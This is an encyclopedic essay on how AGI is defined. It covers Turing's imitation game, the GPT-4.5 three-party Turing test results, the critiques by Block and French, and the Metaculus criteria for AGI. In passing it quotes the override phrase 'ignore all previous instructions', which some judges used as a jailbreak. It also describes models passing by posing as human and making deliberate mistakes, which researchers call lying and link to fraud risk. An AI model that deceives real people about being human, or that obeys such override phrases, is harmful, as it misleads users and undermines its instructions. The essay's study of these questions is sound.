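# Defining Artificial General Intelligence by New Turing-Style Tests or by Full Lists of Criteria

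## What AGI means and what Turing's test was

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, rather than doing only one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers, companies and forecasters share that rough description but attach different conditions to the term.

One way to decide whether a system qualifies as AGI is to let a human judge ask it anything and compare its answers with a person's. This approach goes back to a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Another way is to list abilities and require all of them. The two methods can lead to different results even when everyone agrees on what the system can do. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026),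 the two sides in the ensuing argument largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is older than the term. When the computer scientist John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, he meant machines that could think, learn and reason as people do, and he expected them within months, according to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). The problem proved much harder, and over the following decades most researchers turned to programs that solved one kind of problem at a time, now known as narrow AI.

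The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that AGI and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race. The phrase, which did not catch on, referred to systems that could replace human brains in jobs from running a factory to planning a battle.

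The term came up again, independently, around 2002. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and a conference series followed in 2006. Goertzel wrote in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that the book and the conferences gradually spread the term among researchers.

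Goertzel did not much like the term "artificial general intelligence". He objected to "general" because no real intelligence is good at everything, and to "intelligence" because Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it. But the main rival, "strong AI", already had a different meaning in philosophy, where it stands for the view that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. It also implied that everyone else was building "weak" AI. Two of the meanings that *Generative AI vs. AGI* gives for AGI differ in whether people are the standard. One is intelligence of roughly the general sort that people have, and the other is intelligence that is not tied to a highly specific set of tasks.

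The early users of the term were a small and rather embattled group. Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s, anyone who mentioned building a machine that really thinks was considered "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time but outside the group, described the term as "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), because it implied that some colleagues were doing meaningful work while others were wasting their time on games. Bryson pointed out that some of the work on games later helped the whole field.

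OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". This replaces the psychologist's notion of general ability with an economic one. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank raised up to $40 billion more. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), pursuing AGI was one of the stated aims of both deals.

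The meaning of AGI shifted as the term spread. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and common definitions dropped physical tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people now use the term for something more, either superhuman intelligence or consciousness. But breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were, in Agüera y Arcas's view, general despite being barely articulate.

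The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* (2025) argues that definitions vary to suit the economic interests of those who offer them, and quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when leaders of Nvidia and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

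### The imitation game

Turing faced a similar difficulty with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but does not try to answer it by defining "machine" and "think". He reasoned that if common usage determined what these words mean, an opinion poll could settle the question. He called this absurd and replaced the question with a game.

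Three people play Turing's imitation game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Answers are typed so that the interrogator can't identify the players by their voices. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper the second player becomes a man, which gives the familiar contest between a machine and a human, each trying to pass as the human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must say which is the human.

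The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry"), a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness takes about thirty seconds to answer 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the error there, but later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because accuracy would give it away. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. In another invented exchange, the witness has to defend a line of a sonnet against proposed changes. Turing notes that oral examiners use this method to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

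The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players, or demand practical demonstrations. Turing set these limits to separate intellectual from physical abilities, and he saw no point in penalising a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions.

Turing's paper makes two predictions. The first is that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes, or about six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right half the time, so Turing expected the machine to fool people fairly often but still be identified more often than by chance. He offered the figure as a forecast, though later writers have often treated the resulting 30 per cent error rate as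 a pass mark. The only standard of success he set was a comparison with how often the interrogator errs when all the players are human.

Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

Turing also discusses an objection based on lists of abilities. Some critics grant that machines can do many things but insist that no machine will ever be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, learn from experience, or enjoy strawberries and cream, to take a few of his examples. Turing replies that the critics seldom support such claims and that they generalise from the limited machines they have seen. His reply addresses the claim that machines will never meet the list, but leaves open whether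 a machine that fails an item on it today can already count as thinking.

### Experiment, definition or thought experiment

Scholars still dispute what the game was for. The historian Bernardo Gonçalves argues in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) that Turing never meant it as a practical trial. Turing's paper describes four pairings of players (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) but never settles on one or says how many interrogators a sound result would need. The changes in pairing fit the physicist Ernst Mach's account of thought experiments, in which the basic method is to vary the conditions of an imagined case and watch how one's expectations change. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), also by Gonçalves, likens the game to Galileo's falling bodies.

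On this account, even Turing's choice of conversation was a concession to his critics, who regarded it as the mark of a mind. He had earlier preferred chess as a test of machine intelligence. But in 1949 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be spelled out in full, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson held that speech sets human intelligence apart from that of animals.

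One passage fits this reading less well. Turing writes that the only really satisfactory support for his predictions would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes this as rhetoric, a call to start building machines that learn. That may be right, and Turing's paper leaves out much that an experimenter would need. But Turing does mention doing an experiment, so a literal reading also has some support in the text.

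McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon, two founders of AI research, read the game as a definition. In 1956 they wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking" and liked it because it didn't rely on any notion of consciousness. They also saw a weakness in it, because a machine might in principle play the game by looking up every reply in a suitable dictionary, and few people would say that such a machine thinks.

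*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces practical contests to Joseph Weizenbaum, who used scripted psychological prompts in his 1966 program ELIZA to see whether people would attribute intelligence to a very simple machine. From the early 1990s, the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner offered an annual prize for chatbots, and PC Therapist won the first three rounds. Minsky publicly begged Loebner to revoke the "stupid prize". Researchers have continued to run such tests, and in a 2025 experiment OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a three-party version.

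Two of Turing's views matter for any later test. He said in 1951 that arranging a machine's training to produce a form fixed in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", and Gonçalves concludes from this that a machine built specially to pass does not qualify. Turing also wanted the judges to be average people, not experts on machines. The result of a Turing test depends partly on who the judges are. In a 1948 report, Turing had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that a person who has worked out the rules of its behaviour will be less inclined to regard it as intelligent.

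### Definitions, sufficient tests and necessary criteria

Much of the confusion over AGI comes from failing to distinguish definitions, sufficient tests and necessary criteria. A definition states what AGI is. A sufficient test is one that only an AGI could pass, so any system that passes is an AGI, though an AGI might still fail it. A necessary criterion is a condition that every AGI must meet. A system that doesn't meet it is not an AGI, but meeting it proves little because a narrow program might meet it too.

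Turing offered the game as a sufficient test of thinking. He admitted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and faulty arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also treats the game as only a sufficient condition. McCarthy and Shannon's dictionary machine challenges the claim that passing is sufficient, since it would pass without thinking.

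An all-criteria definition counts a system as AGI if and only if it meets every item on a list. Each item is therefore necessary, and together they are sufficient. Suppose G stands for "the system is AGI", P for "it passes the test", and C₁ to C₅ for meeting each item on a list of five. Supporters of the test hold that P implies G, while supporters of the list hold that G is equivalent to C₁ and C₂ and C₃ and C₄ and C₅.

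Judges question a hypothetical system named Halden for a whole day on any subject they like, alongside a well-educated person, and cannot tell the two apart. The list of criteria requires broad knowledge, sound reasoning, fluent language, the ability to interpret pictures, and the ability to remember next week what one learned today. Halden meets all but the last, because it forgets everything it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends. The judges didn't notice because each of them met it only once.

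Halden is AGI by the test but not by the list. Both sides have the same facts, but they cannot both be right. If passing the test implies being AGI, and being AGI implies having a lasting memory, then everything that passes must have a lasting memory, but Halden passes without one.

To settle the disagreement, one side has to change its standard. The supporter of the test could let the judges come back after a week and ask Halden what they had talked about, in which case Halden would fail. Or the supporter of the list could drop the fifth item, perhaps because some people with brain injuries cannot form new lasting memories and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Either change would alter what "AGI" requires, and we could not decide between them by measuring Halden further.

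Real systems, tests and lists are messier than the ones in the Halden example. But anyone who tries to measure AGI, forecast it, write it into a contract or announce it faces the same questions. Can a system look like AGI to many of the people who question it and still fail the formal criteria? If it can, is the test or the list at fault?

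## The experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test

Before 2025, no machine had passed the three-party form of Turing's game in a controlled experiment. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report that GPT-4.5 passed when it was instructed to play a certain character. Judges picked it as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen ran the study at the University of California San Diego and released a first version of the paper in March 2025. PNAS published the final version in May 2026, with an added set of longer games.

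The two had earlier helped run a simpler, two-party version, in which each judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person. According to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4o passed as human 77% of the time, and real people did so 71% of the time. But a judge in a two-party game can only compare the partner with a general idea of how people talk, and might call everyone human. In the three-party game, the judge can compare two partners directly and knows that one is a person and the other a machine.

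### How the games worked

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates, who took part for course credit, and 158 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, sent the first message in each, and could type up to 300 characters per message. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why they chose that witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

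Four programs took the machine's part. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were the main models under test, while the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from 1966, served as baselines. Each language model worked from a prompt, written instructions that the judge never saw. The plain prompt told the model that it was entering a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also gave the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand, and the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had done best.

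The experiment included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. A machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person, so any machine would pass if bored judges clicked at random. ELIZA is so crude that attentive judges should catch it most of the time.

### The win rates

The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, so guessing would give 50%. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 111 of 147 games among the Prolific users and 74 of 107 among the students:

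(111 + 74) / (147 + 107) = 185 / 254 ≈ 73%

If the judges had decided by tossing coins, GPT-4.5 would have won about 127 of those 254 games, with a standard deviation of 8. It won 58 more than that, which is too many to be luck. The other witnesses did worse.

| Machine witness | Prolific users | Students | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
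| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

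The judges correctly identified ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as the machine in about three games out of four, so they were paying some attention. GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% with the persona to 36% without it. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

LLaMa's pass is less secure than GPT-4.5's. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, and LLaMa with the persona met that condition in both groups. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With only 108 student games, the observed win rate of 45% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 36% to 55%. This problem doesn't affect GPT-4.5, because its win rate was well above 50% in both groups.

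### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into categories, and one game could fall under several. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, on topics such as the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and simply asked whether the witness was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning, like the sums and chess problems in Turing's own examples.

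Judges were most often right when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model disregard its prompt. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been more perceptive to begin with. More popular kinds of questions worked less well, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the models learned from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they may answer such questions easily.

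When the judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept dodging questions. Many judges said they just had a feeling. One of the more reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning by making mistakes as a person would, which is probably not the kind of problem-solving Turing had in mind. Turing did, however, expect his machine to make deliberate arithmetic errors.

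The students were somewhat better judges than the Prolific users. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and they could also quiz each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

### Longer games and stricter conditions

Judges in the earlier games had only five minutes to divide between two conversations, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games with 205 Prolific users in which nobody could stop before fifteen minutes were up. The conversations grew to a median of 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%).

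GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed, though by less than GPT-4.5 had. GPT-5's 59% is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's 73% because the models differ, but LLaMa played under both time limits with the same persona and the same kind of judge. Its win rate among Prolific users fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop is small enough to be chance, but since both rates fell, extra time probably helps judges a little. Fifteen minutes was still too short for them to identify either language model reliably.

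Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit. They ran 37 three-party games with GPT-4-Turbo at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts. Only one judge misidentified the model. They also ran 37 games in which a man imitated a woman, because Turing had measured success by comparison with that game, and found that players of both games needed more than five minutes.

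Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to say models have passed, and they suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their own result can't establish this, because they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5. An older model also did poorly in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where GPT-4o with the plain prompt lost 98 of 125. Separating the effect of time from the effects of the model and the prompt would require testing GPT-5 with the persona and no time limit.

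Motivation may matter as much as time. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) object that Jones and Bergen offered no reward for a correct verdict and didn't check that players understood the rules. They also object to players switching between judging and answering, and they consider a design flawed if about a quarter of judges take ELIZA for a person.

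They tried two designs on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the simple one, each worker chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always an AI, and then judged whether it was a person or an AI. In the enhanced one, the judge spoke with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes. Each player kept one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. If the judge correctly told the person from the AI, the judge and the human witness each earned a bonus that doubled their pay from 50 cents to a dollar. An off-the-shelf language model passed the simple version and failed the enhanced one.

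Five minutes was therefore enough for these judges to identify the model. But Rahimov and colleagues changed so many things that it is hard to say which change made the difference, and they did not test GPT-4.5 with Jones and Bergen's persona. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest paying judges, recruiting experts and playing for an hour or more. Some forecasting questions about AGI already call for long tests with judges who try hard to expose the machine.

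### People and language models as judges

A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's text contains no clues or because the judge misses them. If there are no clues, no judge could do better than chance. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, set out to distinguish these possibilities by having language models judge as well.

Zhao and colleagues used written answers rather than live chats. The answers were about the Strange Stories, short tales of deception, irony or misunderstanding that psychologists use to test whether someone understands what a character is thinking. The researchers paired a person's answer with a model's answer to the same story, and kept only correct answers so that judges couldn't decide based on a mistake. They made 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. Then 3,824 people each judged one pair. About half had to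 find the human's answer and the rest the AI's, and all of them explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained their own answers, as many times as people did.

The measure of success was sensitivity, written d′. If the judge has to find a target answer that may come first or second, H is the proportion of times the judge says "first" when the target is first, and F is the proportion of times the judge says "first" when it is second. Then d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A judge who can't tell the answers apart scores 0, and one who picks the wrong answer more often than the right one scores below 0. A judge with no preference for either position is right about 55% of the time at a d′ of 0.27 and about 84% of the time at a d′ of 2.

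| Judges | Machine answers from | d′, finding the AI's answer | d′, finding the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People found GPT-5 much harder to spot than GPT-4, while GPT-5 was far better than people at spotting its own answers. A simple statistical model that used only twelve features of the text, such as length, typos and punctuation, could tell human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and still tell them from GPT-5's with about 93%. Many people still relied partly on length as a sign of a machine, although GPT-5, unlike GPT-4, did not write longer answers than humans did. Its answers could instead be recognized by their dense punctuation and lack of typos.

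GPT-5 was less good at explaining itself. It could name many of the features that drove its choices but often got their direction wrong. For example, it said that plentiful detail was a sign of a machine, but it treated detail as a sign of a human when choosing.

Nobody had told the models in this study to seem human, and the study used single written answers rather than conversations, so the figures don't show whether GPT-5 would have identified GPT-4.5 playing a slangy introvert. But the distinction between absent clues and missed ones applies to Jones and Bergen's games too. If GPT-4.5's side of the conversations had been indistinguishable from a person's, judges would have picked it as the human half the time, whatever their prejudices. They picked it 73% of the time, so reversing every verdict would have given the right answer in 73% of games. The judges were therefore responding to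 a real difference but misinterpreting it.

Rahimov and colleagues had argued, about an earlier two-party experiment, that if a machine "outperforms" humans at being human, that is a sign the experiment is faulty. Jones and Bergen answer that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Real people also differ in how well they fit that idea, so some humans would regularly beat others. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

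### From passing to intelligence

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled, rising by 37 percentage points, when the prompt gave it a character to play. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same under both prompts, so greater intelligence doesn't explain the increase.

Jones and Bergen don't think the persona undermines the result. Every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and a developer could train the same manner into a model so that it needed no prompt. They also argue that tricks of style alone can't produce a win, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. That last argument looks too strong, because a machine might well win on style if judges decide largely on style and the human witness has made no special effort with it. The argument does show that the model also had to keep up a coherent conversation, since a witness that talked nonsense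 in fashionable slang would presumably have lost. In the university's article, Bergen says that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out what that would take.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect performance would not show that a machine is intelligent. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* works out in detail the kind of dictionary machine that McCarthy and Shannon had mentioned. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers writes out all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps the replies his Aunt Bertha would give, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and types the next line.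 When the judge replies, the machine looks for the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

This machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers supplied all the wit in its answers. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, the brilliant moves are no longer evidence that the player is brilliant. Block concludes that good answers are never enough by themselves, and that it also matters how a system produces them.

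The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block calculates that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's test uses a hundred of them, the list needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If the claim is that intelligence just means the capacity to give sensible answers, an unintelligent machine with that capacity refutes it, even if the machine is only imaginary. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's use of language counts against it, rather than its inner workings.

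Block's argument works against defining intelligence as passing the test, but it is much weaker against treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. A real machine that passes can't be using the giant list, because by Block's figures even an eight-sentence conversation would need 10¹²⁰ entries. Language models such as GPT-4.5 compose their replies as they go along instead of looking them up in a list of finished conversations.

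But Block also described a simpler machine, with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do about as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble in long tests. Such a machine has its best chance in predictable small talk, and most of Jones and Bergen's judges chose to make small talk.

Block also had a simpler worry, that people are easy to fool. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible judges are. Gonçalves counts this among six common criticisms of Turing's test and traces them largely to Weizenbaum's reinterpretation of it. ELIZA's 23% in Jones and Bergen's games partly supports the worry. But the transcripts show that many of the judges it fooled found it sarcastic or rude, which they didn't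 expect of an AI. They were judging a program almost sixty years old by what they expected of current chatbots.

### Seagulls and human quirks

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the opposite criticism. He accepted that any machine that passed a rigorous version of the test would be intelligent, but he thought the test was far too hard and measured the wrong thing. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) describes an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they declare that a machine certainly flies if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. A helicopter, a jet or a bat would fail, because the test detects only flight like a seagull's. French argues that Turing's game likewise tests for human intelligence, so a machine could be extremely intelligent without passing.

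French designed questions to show how deeply the Turing test probes specifically human intelligence. He called them subcognitive because the answers depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, the judge asks each witness to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most English speakers find the first name awful and the second rather sweet, since "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". The judge also asks for ratings of ordinary things, such as dry leaves as hiding places or purses as weapons. Beforehand, the judge gives fifty or a hundred such questions to a group of people and averages their ratings. During the test, the judge identifies the witness whose ratings lie further from the average as the machine.

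French thought banning such questions wouldn't help, because nobody can separate them from ordinary ones. Judging how funny a joke is, or how beautiful a line of poetry is, draws on the same web of associations. French (2000) concluded in *Peeking behind the screen* that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do.

In 2001 Peter Turney replied with a simple program that measured how close together words appear across millions of web pages, and claimed that its answers to subcognitive questions were human-like. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* disputed his claim. Today's language models also learn from patterns in text, on a far larger scale, and GPT-4.5 won its games without physical experiences such as falling off a bicycle or smelling a rose.

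On French's account, questions about human experience should be a good way to catch a machine, but in these games they were among the worst. This doesn't directly refute him, because he was talking about a rigorous test, and Jones and Bergen's judges did not have tables of average ratings for invented cereals.

The results support French's view of what the test measures. The same model passed when it acted like a particular sort of young person and failed when it didn't, and judges took ignorance as a sign of humanity. A machine that answered every question perfectly would probably have lost. We can therefore learn very little about a machine's intelligence from its failing the test, just as the islanders agreed that failing the Seagull Test "proves nothing".

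### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen avoid much of this dispute by treating the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Block's machine is then no counterexample, since a program that nobody can tell from Aunt Bertha can stand in for her at the keyboard, however stupid it is. French's objection is also weaker, because a stand-in for a human ought to have human quirks. It also makes sense that the persona mattered so much, since a substitute's manner has to be convincing as well as its answers.

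On this reading, passing no longer implies general intelligence. Jones and Bergen accept this, saying that no single test of intelligence could be decisive and that they would consider the Turing test alongside other evidence. A judge who mistakes GPT-4.5 for a person has not judged it to be AGI. Nobody in these games asked it to complete a week's work or to recall the conversation a week later, so Halden, the imaginary system that forgets everything when a conversation ends, would have been at no disadvantage. Supporters of a list of criteria can accept the 73% result without calling GPT-4.5 AGI, and so can supporters of Turing-style tests who want a more demanding one.

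The win rate supports a narrower claim about short text exchanges between strangers. Jones and Bergen expect models to be able to replace people in the parts of jobs that consist of brief conversations, and they worry about fraud and manipulation. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones says in UC San Diego's article, and the models seem to be good at lying. Participants in these games who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at telling the models from humans. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users had an advantage, but only when the task was to pick out the AI's answer and the AI was GPT-5.

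## The Metaculus questions that date the arrival of AGI

Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive must first say what would count as its arrival. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects predictions and scores people on their accuracy, so each question comes with resolution criteria, written conditions for deciding whether and when the event has happened. If a question asks for a date, forecasters spread their probability over possible dates, and Metaculus combines their entries into a community forecast. The median is the date by which forecasters collectively think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

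Two Metaculus questions are standard sources of AGI forecasts. One asks about "weakly general" AI and the other sets stricter conditions for "general" AI, and each has attracted nearly two thousand forecasters. Both require a system to meet all four criteria on a list. One criterion on each list is a Turing test, so convincing a human judge is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

### The list for weakly general AI

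The weaker question opened in January 2020. Its original wording, which survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), asks for a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test reliably, at the standard set for the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
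- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" were "small", "it" would mean the suitcase.

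Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because it gives points so rarely that a program can play for a long time without any sign of whether it is doing well. The limit of 100 hours of play makes it harder still. At 60 frames a second, that is 21.6 million frames, while researchers who train programs on Atari games commonly allow 200 million. The game is the only item on the list that requires a system to learn something new over days of practice, which helps justify what may look like an odd requirement for a general intelligence. Halden, the imaginary system that forgets everything when a conversation ends, might well pass the other three tests and fail this one.

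The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays the game. The question's author included this requirement to exclude a bundle of specialised programs joined together to satisfy the list, not as a further test of introspection.

A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The date that counts is when someone first described the system in public. The vote may come much later, so weakly general AI could in principle arrive before anyone agrees that it has.

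### The stricter list

Seven months later came a more demanding question, Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The play-money betting site Manifold runs a market on the same criteria, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* They require a unified system that can:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send each other images and audio files as well as text;
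- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robot hardware and instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to do their best to expose the machine. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. The same rule applies to the model car task.

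The tasks on the stronger list only have to be possible for "at least some humans", whereas those on the weaker list are meant to be within a typical graduate's ability. Few people, if any, could average 90% across 57 academic subjects and also do everything else on the stronger list, so a system could match any particular person quite closely and still not qualify.

The criteria have also changed since forecasters began answering. The February 2026 copy of the question in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised, Tested, and Publicly Announced?* requires an average of 90% on MMLU but no longer sets a minimum for each subject.

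### Which criteria systems have met

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four criteria for weak AGI as met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The same count came up again in March, when Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026).

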